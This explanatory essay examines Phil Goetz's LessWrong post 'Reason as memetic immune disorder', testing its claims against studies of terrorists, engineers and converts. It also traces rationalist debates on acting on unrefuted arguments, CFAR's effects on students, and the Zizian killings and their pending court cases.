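# "Reason as memetic immune disorder" and radicalization by AI-risk arguments

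## What does "Reason as memetic immune disorder" argue, and how well is it supported?

*Reason as memetic immune disorder* is an essay about why intelligent people sometimes do things that less intelligent people would never think of doing. Phil Goetz posted it in September 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded that February. The people and groups that grew up around LessWrong, at first mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area, are called the rationalist community. They try to form accurate beliefs and act on them effectively, and many worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

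The biologist Richard Dawkins used "meme" to mean an idea or practice that spreads from person to person. PhilGoetz treats some memes as infections and asks what keeps most people from falling ill. LessWrong's wiki entry *Memetic Immune System* consists of a quotation from his essay, and in February 2025 users were still linking to the essay in a thread about the killings associated with the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz.

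### The argument

PhilGoetz starts from *The Year of Living Biblically*, in which A. J. Jacobs describes trying to obey every commandment in the Bible for a year. Jacobs soon found that many of them are now impossible, illegal or embarrassing to follow, such as stoning adulterers, wearing tassels and refusing fruit from young trees. Between a third and a half of Americans call the Bible the word of God, but hardly any of them worry about these commandments. PhilGoetz thinks this is because they grew up with the religion and learned which parts to ignore.

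Adult converts missed those lessons. As a boy, PhilGoetz heard missionaries tell stories about new converts in remote places who refused to let women teach them, insisted on Old Testament law, or decided that everyone in the village must confess every sin they had committed against one another. The listeners laughed, and it took him a while to notice that the converts were following the Bible literally.

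He generalizes from these cases that people in every culture pass on some dangerous memes, along with habits and blind spots that stop anyone from acting on those memes. He calls these habits and blind spots "cultural antibodies". He suspects that they build up over generations because less zealous individuals do better, and he thinks they are "often highly illogical". Newcomers lack them, and people who have them can lose them by reasoning, which gives the essay its title. Someone with a memetic immune disorder has lost the blind spot but kept the dangerous idea, and follows that idea to its conclusion.

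The logic holds, because two errors can cancel, and removing only one of them can leave a person worse off. Suppose a woman's kitchen clock runs ten minutes fast, and she always leaves the house ten minutes late by it. She catches her train every day, but she would miss it if she corrected only the clock. PhilGoetz is less clear about a variant he mentions in passing, in which someone sees the danger in a meme but overlooks the blind spots that guard against it. Someone who sees that an idea is dangerous has a reason to drop it, and he does not explain why they would act on it instead.

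PhilGoetz's American example illustrates his argument best. Americans believed that all people are equal but failed to notice that this covered enslaved people, women and men without property. That blind spot kept them from freeing the slaves and extending the vote. Someone who held the belief without the blind spot would be an abolitionist, and by PhilGoetz's definition she would have a memetic immune disorder, even though she would be right. So "dangerous", in his account, can only mean something like "disruptive if acted on", and knowing that someone has lost a cultural antibody is not enough to judge whether that person has gone wrong.

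She makes trouble for his two proposed defenses as well. One is to be very careful on finding yourself at odds with everyone around you. PhilGoetz half withdraws this as soon as he has written it, because he thinks most people already do it too much. The other is to listen to your feelings: if a conclusion repels you, you may have stripped away a protection you needed. An early abolitionist in a slaveholding town was at odds with nearly everyone, and if she had grown up there, her own feelings may well have counseled against her too. The conformity rule has a further weakness, which is that inside a small closed group "everyone around you" means the group. PhilGoetz ends by suggesting that it may help most just to know that the disorder can happen. (Later writers on LessWrong had a good deal more to offer on when to act on an argument.)

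### The 75 terrorists

PhilGoetz proposes that radical Islam is really Westernized Islam. In his account, a Muslim student goes to Europe for college, picks up Enlightenment ideas about reason and about "seeking logical closure over beliefs", applies them to the Koran, and comes home without immunity. His evidence is the only study the essay cites, an analysis of 75 terrorists by the journalist Peter Bergen and the researcher Swati Pandey. He writes that over half had gone to a Western college and only 9% to madrassas, the Muslim religious schools that American officials were then blaming for terrorism.

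The 53 percent in Bergen and Pandey's New York Times article, *The Madrassa Myth* (2005), is the share of men who had attended *any* college, anywhere in the world, so the article does not support that claim. The sample is 75 men behind four attacks: the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in Africa, the September 11 attacks, and the 2002 Bali bombings. The madrassa figure is also wrong, though the error is harmless. Nine of the men, or 12 percent, had attended madrassas, so PhilGoetz seems to have read the count as a percentage.

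A figure for Western education was already in print when PhilGoetz wrote. *The Madrassa Scapegoat* (Bergen and Pandey, 2006) added the London bombings of July 2005, which brought the sample to 79, and counted Western education separately. Of the 79, 54 percent had some college education. Of those who had gone to college, 48 percent had studied in the West, or 27 percent of the whole group, about half of what PhilGoetz claimed. All twelve of the 1993 bombers had been to college, but most of them had studied in the Middle East and North Africa, and only two had graduated from Western colleges.

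A weaker version of the idea might survive the 27 percent figure. PhilGoetz is surely right that only a very small share of the world's Muslims have a Western degree, so 27 percent is still a lot, and the Western-educated men tended to be in charge. All the secondary planners of September 11 had attended college in Europe or the United States, and the mastermind of the Bali attack held a doctorate from the University of Reading. But Bergen and Pandey deliberately picked the worst *anti-Western* attacks, and their own explanation is roughly that planning such attacks takes people with the right languages and skills. They also cite the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, who thinks that foreign students in the West turn to militant Islam because they feel alienated or oppressed there. Neither explanation involves anyone reasoning too consistently about the Koran. And the London bombers grew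 up in Britain, so they hardly fit the story of a student who goes abroad and returns without his immunity.

### Engineers

The Western share looks smaller still in a broader sample. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, including Bergen and Pandey's 75. They found educational information for 284, of whom 196 had gone into higher education, at least 37 of them in Western countries (the records are patchy). That is about one in five of the college-educated, and about one in eight of everyone whose schooling they could trace. But the list includes many Palestinian and Egyptian militants who fought at home, so we would expect the Western share to drop if Western schooling mattered mostly for attacking Western targets.

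Gambetta and Hertog knew the field of study in 178 cases, of which 78 (44 percent) were engineering. Islamic studies came second with 34. In the countries where they could find enrollment figures, engineers made up about 18 percent of male students. They conclude that engineers are three to four times as common among violent Islamists as their share of graduates would predict. In a separate list of 265 extremists living in Western countries, they could identify only 22 degrees, 13 of them in engineering. Their 2016 book, *Engineers of jihad*, again reports a disproportionate share of engineers, using samples that Cherif (2016) puts at 497 radicals from Muslim countries and 344 who were born or grew up in the West.

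Gambetta and Hertog suggest that engineering attracts people who want cognitive "closure", meaning they like clear-cut answers and dislike ambiguity. PhilGoetz blames a search for logical closure, which means accepting whatever your beliefs entail. A person can have a strong desire for clear-cut answers without ever working out what their beliefs entail, so the shared term is not evidence that these engineers are like the people PhilGoetz describes, trained reasoners who meet a sacred text and work out what it implies.

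Their evidence also suggests that the kind of person who chooses engineering matters more than any habit of inference engineers learn in class. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 percent of the male engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 11 percent of the social scientists, and an earlier survey of students found that engineers already ranked highest on this measure among beginners. If training in rigorous thought were the cause, natural scientists should be overrepresented among the militants too, but only seven of the 178 had studied science. Medicine and science graduates were overrepresented in peaceful Islamist movements in the Middle East but not in the violent groups.

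Gambetta and Hertog also don't think the mindset was enough by itself. Governments across the Middle East had told engineers that they would lead their countries into modernity, but then the economies failed and corrupt officials handed out the jobs. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, engineers found work easily, and only 2 of the 20 militants with known degrees were engineers. Thwarted ambition, a preference for order, and harsh repression of the opposition are a better-supported explanation for the men PhilGoetz had in mind, and there is very little left to explain by the loss of blind spots.

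### Converts

PhilGoetz's other empirical premise is that people who convert after the age of about 20 are generally more zealous than people who grew up in the same religion. Six weeks or so after his essay, Pew Research Center's *The 'Zeal of the Convert'* (2009) put something close to this to the test, with data from a large American survey of 2007. Pew Research Center found converts ahead on all six of its measures, though never by much:

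| | Converts | Lifelong members |
|---|---|---|
| Say religion is very important to them | 69% | 62% |
| Attend services at least weekly | 51% | 44% |
| Believe in God with absolute certainty | 82% | 77% |
| Pray every day | 70% | 62% |
| Share their views on God at least weekly | 29% | 20% |
| Say theirs is the one true faith | 27% | 22% |

Mormons were the clear exception, with lifelong members more likely than converts to attend church regularly and to think theirs the one true faith.

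*The Zeal of the Convert Revisited* (Beider, 2021) used the 2014 round of the same survey and found the opposite. Converts tended to be less committed than lifelong members, except for those who had grown up in strict denominations. Beider interprets this as converts keeping some norms of their childhood religion and blending them with the new ones. If that is right, newcomers bring their old antibodies with them.

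Neither survey is a great test of the essay, to be fair. An American who changes churches is a long way from a villager reading the Bible for the first time, and praying daily is not the same as following a doctrine off a cliff. What PhilGoetz really needs is for converts to connect belief to conduct more tightly than other believers do. On that, Snook, in *Zeal of the Convert?*, a thesis on Muslims in the United States, found the opposite: converts' beliefs lined up less directly with their practices. (This came out of an exploratory analysis, after the standard model of Islamic religiousness had fitted the data badly, so it shouldn't carry much weight.)

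The evidence on violence is more favorable to PhilGoetz's argument. Schuurman, Grol and Flower (2016) compiled the available figures in *Converts and Islamist Terrorism*. In Britain, converts made up under 4 percent of Muslims but 12 percent of homegrown jihadists between 2001 and 2013. In France, they made up at most 4.6 percent of Muslims but 23 percent of the fighters who had left for Syria and Iraq. In the United States, however, they made up 23 percent of both Muslims and homegrown jihadists between 2001 and 2013, and their share of jihadists jumped to 40 percent only in 2015. Schuurman and colleagues repeatedly warn that these numbers are rough and that most converts never radicalize.

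Researchers dispute the reasons. Some talk about "converts' zeal", and at least one flatly rejects it. A study of eight Dutch and Belgian Muslims who joined the Islamic State found that most of the converts among them had troubled backgrounds, seemed easily influenced and knew little about Islam, so they had not studied its doctrine too carefully. *Picking Up and Defending the Faith* (Fodeman, Snook and Horgan, 2020) surveyed 356 American Muslims, half of them converts. The converts scored higher on willingness to take radical action, but their greater willingness to engage in activism accounted for the whole difference. A follow-up, *Crisis as Catalyst* (Fodeman, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2023), tied radical intentions to crisis during the conversion.

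The activism result fits an objection that a reader posted under the essay. The reader argued that converting is voluntary and takes some zeal, so converts are zealous before they convert. If so, missing antibodies aren't needed to explain their zeal. A Christian commenter doubted that converts are unusually zealous and named two adult converts with moderate views, Augustine and the geneticist Francis Collins, who became a Christian as a doctor. Neither these two examples nor the missionaries' tales prove much about converts in general. Another commenter noted that the tales might make good stories without being representative.

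### Is there an antibody?

Other commenters disputed the idea that believers are blind to their religion's alarming commandments. One explained that Orthodox Jews have explicit rules about when these commandments apply. Adulterers, for instance, face stoning only while the Temple stands, and then only under conditions that are nearly impossible to meet. Another noted the Catholic position that the death and resurrection of Jesus freed people from Old Testament law. A reply granted this but added that Christians still sometimes cite Old Testament commandments as if they applied. Even if these arguments are bad, the believers who rely on them are reasoning about the commandments, not failing to see them. A convert who ignores the arguments knows less of the tradition than a rabbi does and has reasoned no further.

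The hardest objection concerned compartmentalization (holding a belief in one context without applying it in others). PhilGoetz describes a talk by one of the Dalai Lama's assistants, a Tibetan Buddhist who believed that life, love and the universe as a whole are inherently bad and undesirable. When audience members asked what followed from this, the man had great trouble understanding the questions, and PhilGoetz did not think his English was to blame. The speaker seemed to him to treat each piece of knowledge as a story with its own conclusion and use, without connecting it to the others. PhilGoetz took this to be an extreme case of cultural immunity.

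A commenter asked whether this was a special case of anything, since disconnected beliefs may simply be normal for people. If so, nothing has to block the dangerous inferences, because hardly anyone would make them anyway. Sociologists of religion would tend to agree. Chaves (2010), in *SSSR presidential address rain dances in the dry season*, writes that decades of research show "religious congruence" to be rare. He means three things by congruence, which Patheos' *Religion incongruence as the norm* (2011) quotes: that a person's religious ideas form a consistent network, that practice follows from them, and that they stay active outside religious settings. The ordinary American churchgoer is much like the Tibetan speaker in all three respects.

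PhilGoetz conceded that "antibodies" was "a vague metaphor" for anything in a person's decision process that blocks or sidetracks a dangerous chain of reasoning, and that he hadn't considered whether it was an active block or just an inference that nobody drew. He said the metaphor was good for suggesting that memes and restraints evolve together, but not for working out the exact mechanism. The commenter replied that if people omit almost all inferences, it is a mistake to single out a few of the omissions and call them antibodies. The commenter suggested that people might mostly imitate whoever is around them, and that new religions are disruptive because they tell converts to stop doing that and consult the doctrine.

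PhilGoetz's concession makes the thesis more believable but less useful. The weaker thesis is that people who connect their beliefs more thoroughly than usual will sometimes act on a bad one, which is very likely true. But nearly everybody professes dozens of beliefs they don't act on, so nobody can use the thesis to predict which belief will cause trouble, or in whom. It also fits almost any case after the fact, because when an educated person does something terrible, an observer can always find a belief that would justify the act and a restraint that should have prevented it.

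One commenter in the thread suggested that compartments are useful because people hear far more claims than they can check. They cope by believing each claim only within a narrow setting, where an insane one stays quarantined and one that holds up gradually gains influence over their other beliefs. On this view, someone who resolves to be consistent all at once starts applying every belief everywhere, whether or not it has been tested. Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that in a community whose members insisted on acting on what they profess, selection would work against the dangerous memes themselves and no longer favor blind spots. That may be true in the long run, but in the meantime some members would act on the bad ideas.

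One commenter then applied the essay's argument to its own audience, writing that the same thing happens to someone who is "trying to follow rationality rationally". The commenter argued that becoming more rational can remove a person's protection against crazy ideas without removing the ideas, even when those ideas are themselves "rational" ones. The commenter left readers to work out which ideas popular on LessWrong this applied to.

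A commenter elsewhere in the thread had already offered a possible example, and meant it as praise. Many people enjoy stories about saving the world and say that every life counts equally, the commenter wrote, but when some nerds took both ideas seriously and started the Singularity Institute, an early organization devoted to the risks of advanced AI, almost everyone thought they were weird. Someone replied that wanting to save the world is common, and that the founders seemed weird because their method sounded like science fiction. Both commenters could be right about how outsiders reacted. But whether the founders had lost a protection they needed depends on whether their arguments about AI were sound, and PhilGoetz's essay gives no way to test that.

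## Should people act on arguments they cannot refute?

Someone who can't find the flaw in an argument for a strange conclusion can change her life to fit the conclusion or carry on as before. *Reason as memetic immune disorder* gives her little help in choosing. Other writers on LessWrong soon took up the question. One of them went on to teach reasoning for years and later described what the teaching had done to some of her students.

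### Taking ideas seriously

In *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010), Will Newsome argues for acting on such arguments. He describes a person's beliefs as a web, where taking an idea seriously means changing one belief and then revising every other belief the change affects. Someone who stops believing in God, for example, has many other beliefs to reconsider. Newsome admires Yudkowsky's reaction to the singularity, the idea that machines smarter than people could transform the world. He thinks most people would have found the idea neat and gone off to study string theory, but Yudkowsky saw at once that it affected everything else he believed.

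Newsome argues that people who keep their beliefs apart miss things that matter to them. He mentions statisticians who play the lottery, and an AI researcher who fully accepts that no God watches over the universe but never concludes that a very capable AI could be dangerous. Newsome reads the medical research before a friend has an operation, and he thinks he should also read up on the claim that AI might destroy everyone he loves. LessWrong's reference entry *Taking Ideas Seriously* lists the chance to act sooner as the main advantage of doing so. The obvious drawback, it says, is that people who are bad at evaluating arguments become vulnerable to convincing wrong ones.

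Newsome mostly recommends investigation, which is hard to object to. He wants readers to look for contradictions, work out the reasons for and against an idea, and leave themselves a line of retreat in both directions. But he also idealizes a person whose every action matches their beliefs, and such a person would act fully on mistaken beliefs too. He did warn that certain ideas act like viruses on a fragile brain and are best left alone. According to a notice now at the top of the post, he no longer endorses it, and he explained why in a 2012 post about things he regretted writing.

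PhilGoetz's example of slavery supports Newsome better than anything in Newsome's own post, because slaveholders were comfortable with a blind spot that was catastrophic for the people they enslaved. Compartmentalization protects false beliefs too. A man can keep believing that some people are naturally fit to be owned as long as he never connects that belief with what he knows about the people he meets. Anyone who recommends compartmentalization because it is safe should therefore specify who it is safe for.

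### Bulkheads

A commenter on *Taking Ideas Seriously* replied that minds have compartments for the same reason warships do, to limit the spread of damage. The commenter's example was the biochemist who wrote *Darwin's Black Box*, a carefully researched book arguing that gradual evolution could not have produced the machinery of living cells. The commenter said it took five minutes in an armchair to refute the book's arguments, and that the biochemist would have avoided this gross professional error if he had kept his religion out of his work, as most religious scientists do. The commenter also called the singularity a mistaken idea, and an immensely harmful one if people don't keep it contained.

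One person replied that bulkheads are a bad idea if small holes are common and the crew never fixes a hole that floods only one compartment. Another pointed out that the biochemist had let his religion influence his science but never the reverse. This is a fair point, but letting each influence the other helps only if the better belief tends to win when two beliefs conflict, and a devout person may well give up the better one.

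So a lot depends on how well a particular person settles such conflicts. A later commenter in the thread made this point in engineering terms, saying that throwing away data is normally foolish, but that it may be sensible to keep some inputs out if part of a system handles them badly and repairing that part would be harder.

### When false arguments persuade too

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, thinks most people are in that position. He had found crank histories of the ancient world completely convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that in this field his feeling of being convinced was not evidence that a claim was true, and that he should ignore it and keep the view he had started with. He uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for declining to be moved by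 arguments one cannot refute, because false arguments can be just as convincing as true ones.

Alexander imagines a high school dropout whom any politician, shady businessman or smooth-talking boyfriend could argue into anything. She protects herself by refusing to believe whatever sounds weird, and he thinks she is right to. He thinks taking ideas seriously is a terrible idea "for 99% of people, 99% of the time". He mostly trusts his own reasoning, but not when he knows little about the field and the argument is carefully built and of a kind known to be deceptive.

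A hypothetical example shows why the field matters so much. Suppose a woman hears arguments for 10,000 surprising claims, of which 100, or 1 percent, are true. The arguments for true claims persuade her 90 percent of the time, and the arguments for false ones persuade her 60 percent of the time. She ends up believing 90 true claims and 5,940 false ones. The chance that a claim she finds persuasive is true is therefore 90 in 6,030, or about 1.5 percent, up from 1 percent before she heard the argument.

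Now suppose she knows the field well, and false arguments persuade her only 5 percent of the time. She then believes 90 true claims and 495 false ones, so each has about a 15 percent chance of being true. This improvement comes from rejecting more false arguments. If she had stayed a novice but accepted every true argument, the chance would have risen only from 1.5 percent to 1.7 percent.

A second argument for the same claim helps the expert far more than the novice. If the two arguments are independent and each person finds both persuasive, the expert's probability for the claim rises from 1 percent to about 77 percent, while the novice's rises only to about 2 percent. But arguments from the same circle of friends usually share premises, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

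How cautious to be therefore depends on how well you can judge the field. A structural engineer who becomes convinced that a bridge is unsafe should take this very seriously, but she should give much less weight to becoming convinced that historians have misdated the pharaohs. But people have to estimate how easily they are fooled, and someone who is easily fooled may get this wrong too. When Alexander read the history books, he found both sides of a dispute convincing, though they couldn't both be right. His experience suggests a rough test, which is to read the best case against a conclusion and see whether it feels just as strong.

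A 15 percent chance that an argument is right can be enough to act on, even for someone who doesn't believe it. People buy smoke alarms without believing that their house will burn down. How much confidence an action needs depends on how much harm it would do if the argument is wrong, who would be harmed, and whether the action can be reversed. Multiplying a small probability by an enormous stake won't settle the matter, because a clever enough arguer can always claim that more is at stake. Quitting a career over AI risk needs a good deal more confidence than reading about it for a month, which needs hardly any.

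### Warnings that sounded absurd

The main objection to epistemic learned helplessness is that people who practiced it would have dismissed early warnings that turned out to be right. A commenter in the discussion of *Salvage Epistemology*, a 2022 LessWrong post, cites the germ theory of disease. The commenter says people laughed at it because they couldn't see how such small creatures could exist, let alone cause so much illness, when everyone knew that bad air was to blame. The AI-risk argument had a similar start. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Anna Salamon, who joined the field in 2008, estimates that about twenty people were then working on the danger, the equivalent of perhaps five full-time jobs. If all twenty had refused to believe anything weird, nobody would have been working on it.

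The best reply is that people can decline to act on an argument alone and still act on the results of a test. In Vienna in 1847, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors on his maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell steeply. Doctors who could not judge his theory could still have washed their hands and counted the deaths. A good test rarely comes out positive for a false claim, whereas a well-written essay often persuades people of one. People also don't all have to be equally cautious. If those who know a field investigate its strange ideas, everyone else can wait for results without those ideas being ignored.

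This reply works less well for claims that are harder to test. Many of Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his advice despite his figures, and women kept dying. No such figures exist for AI extinction, because nobody can compare planets that built advanced AI with planets that didn't. Researchers can test parts of the AI-risk argument, such as whether a given system deceives its users, but someone who insists on conclusive evidence of extinction before doing anything has in effect decided to do nothing. Alexander's rule is a good reason not to take large, irreversible steps based on an argument one can't judge, but a much weaker reason to stop looking into the argument.

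### Learning when to trust your reasoning

Salamon (2010), in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, tried to get the benefits of reasoning without the danger. She cites PhilGoetz's essay as a case of what she calls Ostrich Theory, the view that people act more sensibly if they don't think any further, and she accepts much of it. Her examples of people whose theories made their actions worse include most of the early Communists and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with bombs. She also describes friends who were so determined never to say anything literally false that they turned down jobs that required a loyalty oath and wouldn't click "agree" on the terms of a video game. She thinks Kaczynski's beliefs were only "an ordinary amount of crazy" and that he was unusual in acting on them.

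But she compares explicit reasoning to a friend who often gives bad advice. Once you know what he tends to get wrong, you can let him talk and take it with a grain of salt. (A footnote concedes that, according to Yudkowsky, studies show people can't do this. That is a lot to concede in a footnote, though she still expects that keeping track of when the friend is right should help.)

Salamon then makes five practical proposals:

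- Check the track record of habits and customs before replacing them. People who justify a practice badly may still be right to follow it.
- Expect your best theory to be wrong somewhere. Come at the question from several directions, hunt for errors as if your life depended on somebody else's theory, and build safeguards into your plans.
- Be suspicious if your beliefs swing with the last book you read or the last person you talked to. If you can predict what you will believe in a few years, consider believing it now.
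- Keep your gut expectations in view even when you overrule them. She imagines a visitor who advocates Communism and has a sinking feeling all the way through a tour of Stalin's Russia.
- Let your actual wants set some of your priorities. People who announce that they care "above all else" about one abstract goal often end up with no motivation, or doing things they dread.

Her advice about gut feelings improves on PhilGoetz's suggestion to heed feelings of repulsion, because she doesn't treat those feelings as decisive. She wants people to experience their evidence as vividly as they can and see whether their feelings change to match it. An early abolitionist who felt uneasy about her own conclusion could have done that, perhaps by spending time with people who had escaped slavery.

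One reader objected to the advice about predictable changes of mind, saying that reading enough books by advocates of nearly any cause would shift their own beliefs toward it, whether or not it had merit. If so, the shift is not evidence for the cause, and it makes more sense to discount it afterwards than to adopt it in advance. Another reader replied that this isn't true of everybody. While campaigning against Scientology, this second reader had learned so much about it that some former members refused to believe the reader had never joined, but none of that learning made the reader any more inclined to join.

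Another commenter rejected Salamon's diagnosis, arguing that people who keep kosher or die in religious wars aren't especially logical, and that the harm comes from putting ideals above personal gain. Several people disagreed. One argued that great moral failures happen when people stretch a principle to a case it doesn't fit, feel a twinge of conscience and reason their way past it. This person's example was the Catholic Church's opposition to condoms during the AIDS epidemic. Someone else suspected that people join cruel movements because they like feeling superior and fear rejection by their peers, and that the reasoning mostly comes afterwards.

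The thread never settled this question. Probably the most useful remark came from the commenter who blamed idealism, who said they would simply stop any of their own crazy habits that failed to help them. A person can act for decades on a bad theory about saving the world without ever finding out that it is wrong, whereas they would soon find out if the theory were about getting rich.

### What happened to the students

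Salamon had an unusual chance to watch people change their minds. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which she often led, taught reasoning techniques at residential workshops from 2012 to 2020, and around 1,900 people attended a program of four and a half days or longer. Some later worked on AI safety and partly credited the workshops.

Salamon (2020), in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, estimates that over twelve years she had talked with a few hundred people who were coming to take the AI-risk argument and related scenarios seriously. She guesses that this is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some people could no longer buy cocoa without agonizing over it, or sit on a beach with friends without wondering why everyone was making meaningless noises. They dropped hobbies and lost interest in their jobs. Some assumed that a random employee of an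 AI-risk organization must know better than they did what to do with their lives. Some began to wonder whether, with so much at stake, doing what was expedient mattered more than honesty.

Salamon's explanation involves sound rules that many people hold for inadequate reasons, rather than illogical blind spots like PhilGoetz's antibodies. A new atheist may briefly doubt that it is worth getting out of bed, because all his reasons for getting up involved God. There are other good reasons, but he has to find them. Similarly, a person may have learned to value honesty for reasons that seem too small once the whole future is at stake, even though Salamon thinks that many of the reasons for honesty apply even more strongly then. When someone reasons away their old justification for honesty, the remedy is to think further and find a better one.

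She also believes that CFAR's teaching weakened people's defenses. Its instructors taught participants to question their instinctive distaste for certain people and ideas, and to make their goals more consistent. This left some participants treating nearly everything they cared about as a means to a single goal. One class discouraged them from giving reasons like "because it's my job" and told them to name the outcome they wanted. She thinks many of these changes did people good, but that the downsides were easy to underestimate. She recommends that people already unsettled by AI risk talk to others who have been through it and learn about the "unilateralist's curse": when many people could each take some drastic step alone, the one who takes it is likely to be whoever most overestimates its value.

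Salamon (2022), in *Comment reply*, criticized an exercise she had invented called "internal double crux", in which people spend about 90 minutes in conversation with themselves about whether AI risk is real, until their gut and their abstract reasoning agree. She modeled it on how mathematicians reread a proof until they can see why the theorem has to be true. But she gave it a prominent place in some workshops largely because it seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously, and she now suspects that it often helped people talk themselves into things. A man she calls Bob, who had burned out working on AI safety, did the exercise with her, stopped worrying, went back to the work and burned out again about a year later.

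As in the numerical example, a teacher who picks exercises because they persuade people of something she is sure is true doesn't learn how often the same exercises would persuade them of something false. Salamon had hoped that wanting humanity to survive would keep CFAR's methods honest, but it took far too long to learn whether a technique had helped with AI safety. Meanwhile, the staff could see straight away whether participants were impressed and whether they were moving toward careers in the field.

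One commenter on her post suggested that good teaching can backfire in the same way as correcting the fast kitchen clock. People tend to underestimate how long projects take, but they also undervalue distant rewards, so someone who learns only to plan accurately may abandon projects worth finishing.

All of this comes from the memory of one well-placed insider, Salamon, who calls much of it guesswork. She had no comparison group and gives no figures for how common the harms were, and unsettled people were probably more likely to seek her out. Another commenter said the workshops permanently increased their sense of agency. Still, Salamon had strong reasons to think well of CFAR, which makes her criticisms more believable. The harms she describes are mostly exhaustion, lost pleasures and too much deference.

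She didn't conclude that people should return to conventional beliefs. In *Comment reply* she again cites PhilGoetz, this time to support her view that universities and middle-class culture also train people not to think freely. CFAR resumed its workshops in 2025, and in *What's going on at CFAR?* she describes what she wants to do differently. Participants should try a technique because it makes sense to them, in small experiments whose results they can see, and nobody should make large sacrifices for a distant benefit they can't check. She warns that people who get used to deferring to instructors in the belief that it will somehow help with AI risk may later defer to a cult leader.

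Testing an idea with a small experiment is a good answer to Alexander for everyday habits, because someone who tries a new way of planning her week will soon know whether it works. It helps much less in deciding how far to act on the AI-risk argument itself, because no one can find out from a small experiment whether AI is going to kill everyone.

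## Does the thesis explain the killings linked to the Zizians?

The people Salamon worried about mostly ended up exhausted, joyless or too deferential. The blogger Ziz LaSota also attended a CFAR workshop, and prosecutors have since charged at least three people in her circle with murder. Outsiders call the group the Zizians, a name LaSota avoids. Her attorneys say she denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

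### The deaths and the court cases

Six people have died, and *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (Barmann, 2026) gives the order of events. In November 2022, tenants living in box trucks in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with knives and a sword shortly before he was due to evict them. Lind lost an eye and fatally shot one of the group, Emma Borhanian. On December 31, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of group member Michelle Zajko, at their home in Pennsylvania.

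The group then seems to have lain low for about two years. In January 2025 someone killed Lind, a day after the district attorney publicly identified him as the only eyewitness to the attack on him. Days later, on January 20, Border Patrol agents stopped a car on a Vermont highway. The Justice Department's *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont* alleges that Teresa Youngblut got out and opened fire without warning. Agent David Maland died, and another agent killed Youngblut's companion, Ophelia Bauckholt.

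Almost all claims about who did what are still allegations. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reports that seven members of the group were in jail in three states early that year, all awaiting trial. Later news reports mention no convictions.

| Event | Accused | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, November 2022 | Suri Dao, Somni Leatham | Early 2026: awaiting trial after several postponements, with competency hearings pending for Dao |
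| Killing of the Zajkos, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko | June 2026: charged with murder, burglary and conspiracy; she denies involvement |
| Killing of Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Early 2026: awaiting trial |
| Killing of Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Early 2026: awaiting trial, pretrial deadlines on hold; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

Youngblut pleaded not guilty in September 2025, according to VTDigger's *Teresa Youngblut denies murder charge, other offenses in fatal shooting* (2025). Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself. The prosecutor believes Zajko took part in the killings but did not act alone, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

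Police in Maryland arrested Zajko, LaSota and Daniel Blank in February 2025, and in June 2026 all three still faced state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. Fenton (2026) reported on November 12, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she will represent herself in that case. None of the charges reported against LaSota is for a killing.

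### What the group believed

No trial has examined anyone's motives yet, so accounts of the group's beliefs rest on old blog posts and on people who knew some of the members. Many of these people wrote in *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, a LessWrong discussion that Ben Pace opened in early 2025. One participant describes a mix of rationalist and radical political ideas. The rationalist ideas include the historical importance of AI and a warped version of a theory of decision-making. The political ones include veganism and the view that the state is oppressive and that strategic violence against it is justified.

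LaSota added her own theory of psychology, which held that every human being contains two persons, or "cores", one in each brain hemisphere, and that each is permanently good or not good. According to one commenter, she considered herself good in both halves and her followers good in only one. A follower who disagreed with her would then have to suspect that the objection came from the bad half. Another reader of her blog thinks the permanence matters most, because if people who eat animals have evil values and can never change them, persuading them is pointless and violence against them becomes easier to excuse.

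### How readers used PhilGoetz's essay

Two comments posted on February 5, 2025 in *Thread for Sense-Making* cite *Reason as memetic immune disorder*. In one, the commenter writes that the essay seems relevant and that engineers turn up among terrorists more often than the usefulness of their skills can explain. The claim about engineers is true, but Gambetta and Hertog's evidence points to temperament and blocked careers more than to reasoning.

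In the other, gloomier comment, the writer worries that rationality training hurts people if it's taught badly and gives them PhilGoetz's disorder if it's taught well. The writer proposes a course of "pre-rationality", perhaps for the whole first day of each workshop. It would cover the principle that a strange new theory should still add up to normal life, and "ethical injunctions", rules against things like murder that a person keeps even when an argument seems to favor breaking them. The workshop might send home anyone who didn't understand.

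An injunction improves on PhilGoetz's antibodies because a person can adopt it knowingly. She only has to recognize that people who reason their way to murder are nearly always wrong, and that she would feel just as convinced as they did if she made the same mistake.

Neither comment says which dangerous idea the members had once held harmlessly, or what had stopped them from acting on it. There is also some evidence against blaming the teaching. Hundreds of people went through the workshops without joining anything violent, and a participant from Vienna wrote that the rationalist community there shares none of the craziness reported from the Bay Area. Someone else suggested counting the seriously harmful members per thousand in many movements, then looking at what the safest ones have in common. Nobody in the discussion had those figures, so it's hard to say whether the rationalist community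 produces more violence than other groups of its size.

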